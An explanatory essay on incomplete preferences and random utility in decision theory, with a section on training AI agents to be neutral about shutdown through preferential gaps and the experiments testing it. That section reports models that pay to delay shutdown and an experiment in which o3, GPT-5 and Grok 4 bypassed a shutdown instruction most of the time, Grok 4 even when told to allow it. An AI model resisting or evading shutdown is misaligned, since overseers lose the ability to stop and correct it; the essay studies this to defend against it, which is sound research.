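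The average of the two functions in the table is an Aumann utility. It gives 3 to A, 4 to A+ and 3 to B, so it correctly ranks A+ above A. But it implies that the person prefers A+ to B and is indifferent between A and B, and both claims are false. Changing the weights only replaces these errors with others. If adventure gets between half and three quarters of the weight, B ranks between A and A+. If adventure gets more than three quarters, B ranks first.

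Someone choosing on the agent's behalf can still use an Aumann utility, because the agent never ranks the option with the highest expected value below another on offer. But an observer who reads every difference in its values as a preference may attribute preferences to the agent that it does not have.

### A set of utility functions

The only comparison shared by all three complete rankings of the jobs is that A+ is better than A, and this is the person's only actual preference. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller proved that every partial ranking consists of exactly the comparisons shared by all the complete rankings that extend it.

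Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the corresponding result for lotteries. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. An agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive, rank every lottery at least as high as itself, and satisfy independence and continuity if and only if there is a non-empty set U of utility functions such that

p ranks at least as high as q ⟺ the expected value of u under p is at least its expected value under q, for every u in U.

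This is a multi-utility representation. Its theorem drops the completeness axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and changes the continuity axiom. The old continuity axiom required a point of indifference, which an agent that cannot rank some pairs of options may not have. The new one requires that if one mixture ranks at least as high as another while their proportions approach some limit, it also does so at the limit. Leonetti extended the multi-utility theorem to infinite lists of outcomes and proved that it can fail when there are too many outcomes to list.

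A set of utility functions can predict preferences about new options, as a single function can. Suppose the person can swap the accounting job (A) for a lottery with a 70% chance of A+ and a 30% chance of B. The lottery's expected utility is 3.3 for adventure and 4.1 for security, compared with 2 and 4 for A. Both scores are higher, so the person prefers the lottery even though B is one of its prizes. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the lottery's security score falls to 3.8, which is below A's. The two functions then disagree, so the person does not rank the lottery against A.

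The proof of the theorem represents preferences geometrically. Independence implies that a preference between two lotteries depends only on how the probability of each outcome differs between them. In the jobs example, let a and b be the changes in the probabilities of A+ and B when one lottery is swapped for another. The probability of A changes by whatever amount keeps the total at 1. The swap raises expected adventure by a + 2b and expected security by a − 2b. For neither to fall, a must be at least twice the absolute value of b. On a graph with a and b as its axes, the acceptable swaps form a wedge with its point at the origin.

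Any preferences that satisfy the conditions produce a shape like this. Independence lets us scale an acceptable swap up or down, and together with transitivity it lets us add two acceptable swaps to get a third. Continuity ensures that the wedge includes its edges. The result is a closed convex cone, and every such cone is the overlap of some collection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the swaps that do not lower the expected value of one utility function, which is an assignment of numbers to outcomes. If the preferences are complete, the wedge in the example opens out to at least half the plane, so a single function is enough.

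The theorem also establishes how far the set is unique. We can change the scale of any function in the set, as with a single utility function, and add averages of the functions and limits of those averages, without changing the preferences. Two sets that represent the same preferences must generate the same collection of functions in this way. The number of functions is therefore not a count of the agent's values or subagents. For example, adding the average of adventure and security makes three functions without changing any preference. Gorno showed that we can always choose a set made up entirely of Aumann utilities, so that each function by itself respects every strict preference.

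This freedom also makes averaging unreliable. If we multiply the adventure scores by ten, the two functions still represent the same preferences, but their averages become 12 for A, 17.5 for A+ and 21 for B, so skydiving moves from a tie for last place to first.

A range of utilities can also reflect an observer's ignorance rather than gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose again that the traveller's utility is 1 for Cardiff and 0 for Amsterdam, and that the functions in the traveller's set give Bangkok utilities from 0.6 to 0.9. The traveller prefers Bangkok to a lottery with a 50% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, prefers the lottery if the chance of Cardiff is 95%, and does not rank the two if it is 75%. An observer who has seen only a few choices by a traveller with complete preferences might also conclude that Bangkok's utility is between 0.6 and 0.9. More observations would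 narrow the observer's range, but they would not make the first traveller rank Bangkok against the 75% lottery.

Uncertain beliefs can also produce gaps. Suppose a person who only wants more money on average thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 50%. They will pay up to $3 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and sell one for $5 or more, but at $4 they have no preference about trading. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes this "indecisiveness in beliefs" from indecisiveness in tastes. Truman Bewley modelled indecisiveness in beliefs with one utility function and a set of probabilities. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane allowed for both kinds with sets of probability–utility pairs, and *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) gives a simpler set of axioms for agents of this kind.

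### Picking without preferring

Danan points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences in a straightforward way only if we already assume that the preferences are complete. This counts against a common defence of completeness, reported in *Constructive Decision Theory*, that "people, in the end, make choices".

Suppose the person with the two utility functions goes with adventure whenever the functions disagree. This person picks B over A+, B over A and A+ over A, just as someone who ranks B first, A+ second and A third would. An observer could not detect the gaps in the person's ranking from any record of such picks. Someone who decides by mood might pick A over B on Monday and B over A+ on Tuesday, while always picking A+ over A. An observer who treats every pick as a strict preference will conclude that this person's preferences are circular.

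The statistician Leonard Savage discussed the difficulty in 1954 and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to", which is automatically complete because two options can't each be strictly preferred to the other. But when the agent's preferences are incomplete, this relation is not transitive. A+ is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A, yet A+ is preferred to A.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that choices can still distinguish gaps in an agent's ranking from indifference. The observer has to know every option that the agent would accept from each menu, not just the one it picks. They assume that the agent accepts any option unless it prefers another one on the menu. The table compares two agents that both prefer A+ to A.

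| Menu | Accepts if indifferent between A and B | Accepts if there is a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |

The agents behave identically when the menu contains only A and B. When A+ is added, the indifferent agent rejects both A and B, while the agent with a gap rejects only A. In general, an agent that is indifferent between two options accepts both or rejects both whenever both are on the menu. An agent reveals a gap if it accepts B and rejects A from one menu but accepts A from another menu that also contains B.

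The agent with a gap violates the standard consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under that axiom, an agent that has ever accepted A when B was available must also accept A whenever both are on the menu and it accepts B. Eliaz and Ok replace this with a weaker condition. The agent must accept A from a menu if, for each option it accepts there, it has accepted A from some menu containing that option. The agent in the table never accepts A when A+ is available, so the weaker condition allows it to reject A from the last menu. Eliaz and Ok proved that an agent satisfies this condition exactly when it accepts every available option that its preferences, which may be incomplete, do not rule out.

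Their method also needs a rule for labelling the pairs that the agent does not rank. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, explain that the method counts two options as a tie if every third option compares with both in the same way, and as a gap otherwise. The third option can be one of the originals with a little money added, as in the small-improvement test. An observer who has no suitable third option will label a real gap "indifference". *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that the labelling rule places no further restriction on what the agent accepts. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, concludes from this that an agent with gaps in place of all its ties would behave identically. Choices can therefore refute indifference under this method,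 but they can't establish it.

Gerasimou instead lets agents put off choosing. In this model, an agent chooses only if some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise it defers. An agent that is indifferent between A and B will accept either, whereas an agent that doesn't rank them against each other will never take one while the other is available.

Gerasimou tested both models by showing each subject 50 menus made from six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. Subjects could select as many pairs as they liked from each menu, and at the end they received a pair from one menu drawn at random. Anyone who had selected everything on that menu got a random pair from it, so selecting everything risked getting a less preferred pair unless the subject was indifferent between them all. Anyone who had selected only some of the pairs but then wanted one of the others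 lost £1.20. Half of the subjects could also defer choosing, which cost 30p.

Of the 273 subjects in the analysis, 34% came close to maximising a utility function and 22% came close to one of the two models with incomplete preferences. Nearly two thirds of the latter group had both ties and gaps. Models with gaps allow more patterns of choice than utility maximisation does, which gives them some advantage in this comparison. Still, *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports a similar result from a related experiment, in which most subjects who departed from utility maximisation by deferring fitted a model with gaps better than a complete ranking.

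A set of utility functions may not describe some people either, because it still requires transitive preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found incompleteness and intransitivity in the same experimental data. Leonetti represents preferences that satisfy independence but may be neither complete nor transitive. The representation uses a family of sets of utility functions, and p ranks at least as high as q if every set contains at least one function that ranks them that way. However, according to *Ever since Ellsberg*, nobody has tested a model that allows both incompleteness and intransitivity against people's choices.

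People who train language models on human preferences usually don't collect multiple selections or deferrals. In the usual procedure, an annotator sees two answers and has to pick one, with no way to report that they are incomparable (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*). An annotator who finds them incomparable may pick one today and the other next week. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system that assumes complete preferences will then wrongly treat the annotator's incomplete preferences as imperfect rationality.

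## Does an agent with gaps in its preferences lose out?

If preferential gaps leave an agent worse off, a capable agent has a reason to close them, and training or competition may also close them. A single utility function would then describe capable agents well, however many gaps they started with. The main argument that gaps are harmful uses a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something it ranks below what it had at the start.

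### The money pump for completeness

The person from the previous section prefers the better-paid accounting job (A+) to the ordinary one (A), and ranks neither against skydiving (B). If they hold an offer of A+ and an agency offers to exchange it for B, they may accept, because they do not rank B below A+. If the agency then offers to exchange B for A, they may accept again, because they do not rank A below B either. They would end up with A, although they could have kept A+ and knew from the start which offers were coming. Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997. Johan Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which uses money pumps to defend all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

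This pump is weaker than the one for circular preferences. The customer who trades pizza slices in a circle strictly prefers each new slice, and can stop only by turning down a trade they want. The job-seeker can stop at either step without acting against any preference. So the argument needs the further premise that an agent with no preference between two options may pick either one, regardless of what it gave up earlier.

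This premise matters a great deal because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) reviews the theorems that writers on AI cite for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk needless losses. None of them shows that an agent with incomplete preferences risks such losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It implies that an agent's policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities if no other policy does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all the rest. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are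 complete and transitive.

### Rules that avoid the pump

In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed that agents with gaps in their preferences should trade only for something they strictly prefer. The pizza-sharing committee in the previous section follows this rule, because either member can veto a swap. A job-seeker who follows it keeps A+ when the agency offers B, so the pump never starts. Wentworth concluded that a system can be safe from exploitation without maximising any single utility function, and that a committee of utility maximisers is a natural model for such a system.

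The rule does badly when the offers come in the opposite order. Suppose the job-seeker holds A, and the agency will offer B in exchange for A and then A+ in exchange for B. A job-seeker who trades only for something better refuses B and keeps A, though making both trades would have given them A+.

Under Thornley's policy, the agent instead remembers which options it has turned down and never chooses anything it ranks below one of them. The job-seeker may give up A+ for B, but must then refuse A. Thornley also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. This would be a problem only if the agent preferred Y to Z. But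 then Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned X down, because it would have known that only worse options remained.

### Would the agent gain by committing in advance?

Later in 2023 Wentworth, now writing with David Lorell, reversed his view. In their version of the pizza example, John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee therefore never gets from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both members would prefer to end up with pepperoni.

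They could agree to drop these vetoes. Suppose that over 100 evenings they start with mushroom on 60 and anchovy on 40, and that each evening someone offers them one swap, either from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni. Without vetoes they eat anchovy on 60 evenings and pepperoni on 40. John may think this is a bad deal because they eat anchovy on 20 more evenings. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. David gives up his veto for certain, and John draws lots and gives up his with probability two thirds. On average they now eat mushroom on 20 evenings, anchovy on 40 and pepperoni on 40. They eat as much anchovy as before the agreement, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on 40 evenings.

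Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agreement like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against some third option. Each agreement fills a gap in the agent's preferences, so an agent that can commit in advance should keep filling gaps until a utility function describes it.

Thornley replied that the gain exists only because the committee turns down everything it does not strictly prefer. He proposed the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson devised for agents with several probability functions. An agent following the Caprice Rule rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that none of its utility functions ranks lower and at least one ranks higher. It picks arbitrarily among the rest. A job-seeker who holds A and foresees both trades will not keep A, because they can trade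 A for B and then B for A+. Similarly, a committee that foresaw the offer of pepperoni would accept anchovy without any agreement.

This defence requires foresight, but Thornley argues that an agent without foresight has no reason to change its preferences either. A job-seeker who keeps A and never learns that B would have led to A+ has made a mistake only in the sense that someone does by not buying a winning lottery ticket. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore works best when the foresight comes from outside a short-sighted agent, such as from a designer or a training process. Even a designer needs to know which opportunities are likely. If B is as likely to lead to A+ as A is to lead to an improved B, an agent will miss an improvement half the time whether it always picks A or picks at random.

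Wentworth objected that real agents can look ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agency will offer A+ to anyone who has taken B. Choosing B is then a lottery between A+ and B. This lottery scores higher than A for adventure but lower for security, so the Caprice Rule permits choosing either A or B.

One critic thought this was still a mistake, since the lottery never gives the job-seeker anything they rank below A and sometimes gives them something better. Thornley answered that this principle leads to circular preferences. Suppose A− and B− are slightly worse versions of the jobs, and B+ is a slightly better version of skydiving. By the critic's principle, the job-seeker must prefer B to a coin toss between B− and A+, and that coin toss to A. They must also prefer A to a coin toss between A− and B+, and that coin toss to B, which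 completes the circle.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can still improve its chances. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B, and someone then improves whatever is in the left box. The left box now gives an even chance of A+ or B+, and the right box gives an even chance of A or B. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a rational agent must prefer the left box, even though, however the coin landed, the agent does not rank the contents of one box against those of the other. Modelling the agent with a set of utility functions gives the same answer, because every function in the set gives the left box a higher expected value.

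### Do the gaps close anyway?

Under the Caprice Rule, a job-seeker who gave up A+ for B has to refuse A, while one who started with B may accept it. An observer who sees only the current offer therefore cannot predict how either will respond. Each arbitrary pick also restricts later ones, so critics of the rule suspect that an agent following it will behave more and more as if it ranked every option.

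Sami Petersen examined this worry, which he calls trammelling, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His rule resembles Thornley's. At each point the agent starts with the plans it now finds acceptable, rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point, and picks any of the rest. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, if it reasons backwards from its last decision. The same holds for an agent that makes a fresh plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The preferences need not be transitive, as long as no chain of options, each ranked at least as high as the one before, ends in an option ranked strictly below the first.

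In discussing trammelling, Petersen distinguishes what a rule permits from what an agent happens to do. A mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water picks one arbitrarily. If it picks the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay to water. The same is true of any plan an agent picks at the start, if it knows what choices lie ahead or has probabilities for them.

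The argument does not cover options that the agent had never thought of. For these, Petersen proves a result about agents whose options divide into classes, where the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. In that case, at least one option from each class remains open to the agent however many new options appear. The two accounting jobs form one such class and skydiving forms another. But many incomplete preferences do not divide up like this. If a third job offered more adventure and more security than either accounting or skydiving, the agent could rank it against each of them, though it cannot rank them against each other.

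In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that an agent picks its plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete. For judging whether a system is safe, its behaviour matters more than what else its rule would have allowed. Petersen answers that an agent's choice on one occasion doesn't reliably predict its next. Suppose it picks B from a menu of A, A+ and B. An observer might explain this as indifference between A+ and B. If the next menu contains A+, B and B+, the observer must then predict that the agent will choose B+, but an agent with a preference gap may well choose A+.

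Thornley and Petersen seem right that the threat of exploitation does not force a capable agent to have a single utility function. But their argument does not show that the agent would keep its gaps. An agent that prefers A+ to A has a reason to resist any change that would reverse this preference, because it would then choose A, which it now ranks lower. It has no such reason to resist gaining a preference between A and B where it now has none, because this would not make it choose anything it now ranks below the alternative. Thornley concedes that such an agent may not mind losing its gaps, and calls this a serious limitation. Whether capable AI systems have gaps may therefore depend mostly on how people train them.

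### Using gaps to make AI systems accept shutdown

Thornley wants designers to create gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose, to solve the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley has proved that, under fairly standard conditions, an agent will try to keep the button unpressed if it prefers what would happen then, and will try to get it pressed if it has the opposite preference. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

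He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent might prefer collecting three coins to collecting two before a shutdown at noon, and likewise before a shutdown at midnight, but it would not rank any noon trajectory against any midnight one.

An agent that cares how many coins it collects, but never pays to change its shutdown time, must have a gap in its preferences rather than indifference. Suppose it were indifferent between collecting two coins before a noon shutdown and three before a midnight shutdown. Since it prefers four coins by midnight to three, it must also prefer four by midnight to two by noon, so it would pay something to delay the shutdown.

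Outside a laboratory, an agent rarely chooses between definite trajectories. Instead, its actions change the probabilities of earlier and later shutdowns. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds more premises. They assume that an agent with no preference between two options would rather not give up anything to shift probability from one to the other. Someone who is happy to let a coin decide, for example, wastes money by paying to bias it. They also assume that resisting shutdown always has a downside, so that for every possible shutdown time the agent does at least as well by not resisting, and for some it does better. They call the argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

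### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, but the agent can press a button that adds four more and lets it reach a more valuable coin. An agent trained with an ordinary reward for coins learns to press the button almost every time.

Their alternative, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories or DReST, puts the agent through the same grid 64 times in a row. In run i, a coin of value c earns

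λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose that after ten runs the agent has chosen the long run eight times and the short run twice. An even split would be five each. Another long run earns 0.9³, or about 0.73, times the usual reward, and a short run earns about 1.37 times as much. The agent cannot tell one run from another, so it cannot simply alternate. The best it can do is to choose the length at random, with equal probabilities, and then collect as much as possible.

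The agents learned to choose both lengths almost equally often. They scored 0.99 on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing both equally often, while agents with the ordinary reward scored 0.20. The first group collected 90% of the value available for the length they chose, compared with 94% for the second.

Thornley and colleagues count random choice between two lengths as the absence of a preference, but an indifferent agent might choose at random too. In a further experiment, they kept one coin's value at 1, varied the other's from 0.01 to 100, and trained new agents for each value without dividing by m. For every value between 0.1 and 10, the score stayed above 0.5, which means that the agents chose each length at least 11% of the time. So even a large improvement to one option did not make agents choose it every time. This resembles the pattern in the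 small-improvement test, although no single agent faced both the original and the improved option.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. On grids not seen in training, their coin-collecting agents scored about 0.75 for choosing length at random. Depending on the training algorithm, these agents also collected 11% or 18% more of the value available for their chosen length than agents trained with the ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that the randomness prevented overfitting.

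For the language models, the researchers wrote prompts with four options: a better and a worse short run, and a better and a worse long run. After training, both models almost never picked a worse option. The researchers then tested whether the models would give up points to make a later shutdown more likely. Suppose a model is equally likely to shut down early, scoring 10 points, or late, scoring 100. It could raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%, but would then score only 9 or 90. This trade raises the expected score from 55 to about 82, but a model that is neutral about shutdown should refuse it because it lowers the score for each shutdown time.

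| Model | Chance of picking a long run, before training | After | Chance of paying to delay shutdown, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% | 50.2% | 41.8% | 22.7% |

The training included no choices of this second kind, so the fall in payments is evidence for the theory. But the theory requires that the agent never pays, and the results fall well short of that. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports control tests in which the two models behaved differently. Qwen favoured influencing the shutdown when this improved its score for each shutdown time, as it should. Llama remained reluctant even then, which suggests that it had partly learned to leave shutdown alone rather than to be neutral about it. Both are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for a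 capable agent on a long task.

### Is the gap worth its price?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these agents lose a great deal by being neutral. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and gives it time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if it could collect a thousand coins in the extra steps. The experiments' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, but the experiments have not tested this.

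Thorstad also doubts that designers need the gaps. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only what happens afterwards. Thorstad contrasts this with a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it than not, but prefers to drop it when told to. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. It may also conclude from the request that carrying on would be dangerous.

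The evidence from existing models does not settle the question. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. This supports Thorstad's view that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. However, Thornley intends preference gaps as a safeguard for systems whose goals have gone wrong, and such a system might understand a request and still disregard it.

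Benavoli and colleagues propose to keep the agent's own ranking complete and give up continuity instead. They start with a utility function that adds a value for the task to a value for how the agent responds to the shutdown instruction. The second value has to depend on the instruction, since people want the agent to stop when they say "shut down" and to carry on when they don't. It also has to outweigh any possible gain from the task, which no finite number can guarantee. They therefore use a lexicographic utility, which ranks options first by whether the agent obeys the instruction and compares their value for the task only when there is a tie.

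Such an agent has no reason to evade an instruction it has received, but strict priority can have odd effects under uncertainty. If the agent ranks lotteries first by the probability of obeying, it will give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability from 99.8% to 99.9%, perhaps by spending all day checking whether anyone has sent an instruction. Thornley's neutral agent would give up nothing for such a change in probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues point to a more immediate difficulty. A preference that reverses with the instruction is hard to learn from preference data, even though it is simple to state.

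## What does utility mean when choices are partly random?

An annotator who picks one answer today and the other next week may be unable to rank the two, but people also reverse choices between options they seem able to rank. According to the economists Agranov and Ortoleva, studies consistently find that people who face the same options many times often choose differently. This happens even when they get no feedback, so they learn nothing by trying something new, and when the experimenter pays out only one choice, so they gain nothing by spreading their picks.

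If an agent maximises a single utility function, its choices can vary only between options with exactly equal utility. An observer who assumes such a function therefore has to read every reversal as indifference. In 1959, Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned that this "would probably make indifference all-pervasive", as quoted in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024). Ok and Tserenjigmid consider someone who picks one option over another 99% of the time. Indifference with a very lopsided way of breaking ties could explain this, but more plausibly the person prefers the first option and occasionally makes a mistake or is in a different mood.

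### A fixed utility plus noise

A random utility model keeps the single utility function but adds a random disturbance to each option's utility whenever the agent chooses. The agent then picks the option with the highest total. If Bangkok has utility 0.75 for the traveller and the lottery has 0.7, the traveller usually goes to Bangkok, but takes the lottery whenever its disturbance exceeds Bangkok's by more than 0.05.

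The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927 for judgements such as which of two weights is heavier. He assumed that the sensation each weight produces varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell-shaped curve. The general definition in *Time will tell* (2018) allows other shapes and requires only that the random difference between two options equals, on average, the difference between their utilities.

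In 1959 another psychologist, R. Duncan Luce, derived a specific formula from a different assumption, that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on the menu. If a traveller picks Bangkok twice as often as Amsterdam, and Cardiff twice as often as Bangkok, we can give Amsterdam a weight of 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 4. The chance of picking a city from any menu is then its weight divided by the menu's total weight, so Cardiff's chance is 4/7 when all three are on offer.

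Logit choice is Luce's rule with the weights written in terms of utility. The probability of picking option i is

P(i) = exp(u(i)/s) / Σ exp(u(j)/s),

where the sum runs over every option j on the menu and s is the scale of the noise. When s is close to zero, the agent nearly always picks the option with the highest utility. When s is very large, it picks almost at random.

This rule also results from a random utility model in which the disturbance to each option is s times an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). To see why, let e(i) be the draw for option i, and let T(i) = exp(−u(i)/s − e(i)). The option with the highest total utility has the smallest T. By the Gumbel formula, T(i) is greater than t with probability exp(−w(i) × t), where w(i) = exp(u(i)/s) is Luce's weight. T(i) therefore has the same distribution as the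 waiting time for an event that happens at a constant average rate w(i), such as the decay of a radioactive atom. The agent chooses the option whose event happens first. Each event's chance of happening first is proportional to its rate, so the agent chooses option i with probability w(i) divided by the sum of all the weights.

*Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) made the model practical for economists. If the utility of a bus journey is a weighted sum of features such as its cost and duration, an observer can estimate the weights from commuters' choices and then predict how many would take a faster bus.

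### Only the ratio of utility to noise shows

Under the logit formula, an agent choosing between two options whose utilities differ by d picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/s)), where s is the noise. If d and s are both 1, the agent picks the better option 73% of the time. Halving s to 0.5 raises this to 88%. Doubling d instead has the same effect, because the probability depends only on d/s.

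If one traveller picks Bangkok over Amsterdam 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time, we can't tell whether the second has a stronger preference or is just less erratic. The usual solution is to set the noise scale to 1 and interpret only the ratios between utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, do this for language models that make medical diagnoses. A model can diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They use its decisions and the probabilities it gives for the illness to estimate the penalties it attaches to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Penalties of 10 for a missed illness and 2 for a false alarm, with a noise scale of 2, would produce the same decisions as penalties of 5 and 1 with a noise scale of 1. The decisions could show only that the model treats a missed illness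 as five times as bad as a false alarm.

Ratios of utility differences are still informative, and they give us cardinal utilities without lotteries. Suppose a traveller picks Cardiff over Amsterdam 98% of the time, Bangkok over Amsterdam 95% of the time and Cardiff over Bangkok 73% of the time. In units of noise, the utility differences are about 4, 3 and 1, which puts Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Lotteries might put it elsewhere, because they measure what risks the traveller would accept rather than how reliably the traveller picks one city over another.

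Combining a utility function with logit choice can wrongly predict that a more cautious agent takes the safe option less often. Suppose an agent can have $2 for certain or an even chance of $1 or $3, and is described by the common utility function 1 − exp(−a × dollars), where a higher value of a means greater caution. With a noise scale of 0.1, logit choice predicts that the agent takes the safe $2 about 68% of the time if a is 1.1, but only 51% of the time if a is 5. When a is large, the function gives all three amounts almost the same utility, so the noise makes the choice close to random. The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed that this problem can prevent such models from identifying an agent's attitude to risk.

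The results also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Suppose the traveller's utility for Bangkok is higher than that for the lottery by 1 on 60% of occasions, and lower by 2 on the rest. The traveller picks Bangkok more often, although the lottery has the higher utility on average, so a logit model fitted to the choices would rank the two the wrong way round. *Time will tell* proposes also using response times, on the assumption that people choose faster when the difference in utility is larger. This traveller would be slow to pick Bangkok and quick to pick the lottery, which would alert the observer to the problem.

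### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on the menu. This assumption, called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", is often false. It differs from the independence axiom for lotteries.

In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Logit choice keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at one to one, and the two buses must be equally popular, so it predicts that the commuter will choose each of the three a third of the time, which means driving falls from 50% to 33%. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

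The mistake comes from giving each option an independent disturbance. Whatever makes the blue bus unappealing, such as rain at the bus stop, makes the red bus equally unappealing. If the two buses share a single disturbance, the model gives the sensible answer of 50%, 25% and 25%. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and propose a model whose disturbances can be correlated. The logit model remained popular because it is much easier to compute.

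Correlated disturbances cannot explain every effect of the menu. In any random utility model, adding an option cannot make an existing option more likely to be chosen, because an existing option that has the highest total on the larger menu would also have had it on the smaller one. But marketing researchers have known since the 1980s that when people choose between products A and B, adding a third that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B can make them choose A more often. Even with noise, a utility function cannot describe a person who responds this way unless utility may depend on the menu.

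Random utility models also limit how often an agent can make certain choices between pairs. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) sets out the most general version, in which each choice comes from a type of chooser drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and each type has a consistent strict ranking of the options. No such ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each type agrees with at most two of these comparisons. The frequencies of the three choices therefore add up to at most 200%, so no such model can describe an agent that makes each of them 80% of the time.

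### Where the randomness comes from

Suppose an observer's records show that Bangkok and the lottery were chosen equally often. The traveller may have a fixed utility function that gives the two the same value, and each pick may depend on small lapses of attention or errors of calculation. Or the traveller's tastes may change, so that they prefer the certainty of Bangkok on half of all days and the gamble on the other half. The records may also come from many travellers, half of whom always go to Bangkok and half of whom always take the lottery. Finally, a traveller may deliberately toss a coin to choose.

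McFadden was thinking of differences between people. In Access Magazine, he recalled reasoning in the mid-1960s that when people's tastes differ, features such as cost determine the point at which they switch from one option to the other. On this reading, each commuter can be entirely predictable, and the probability arises because the observer doesn't know which commuter is choosing. As *Revealed Stochastic Preference* notes, random utility can represent both differences between people and changes in one person's tastes, so surveying each person only once cannot separate the two.

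The estimated utility means something different in each case. If the randomness consists of errors, the function describes what the traveller would choose without them, and more time to think should make the choices more consistent. If tastes change, no ranking is right for every day, and a travel agent who always books the holiday with the highest average utility will sometimes book the wrong one. In the mixed population, the function may describe nobody, because the average traveller is undecided between Bangkok and the lottery while each actual traveller prefers one or the other.

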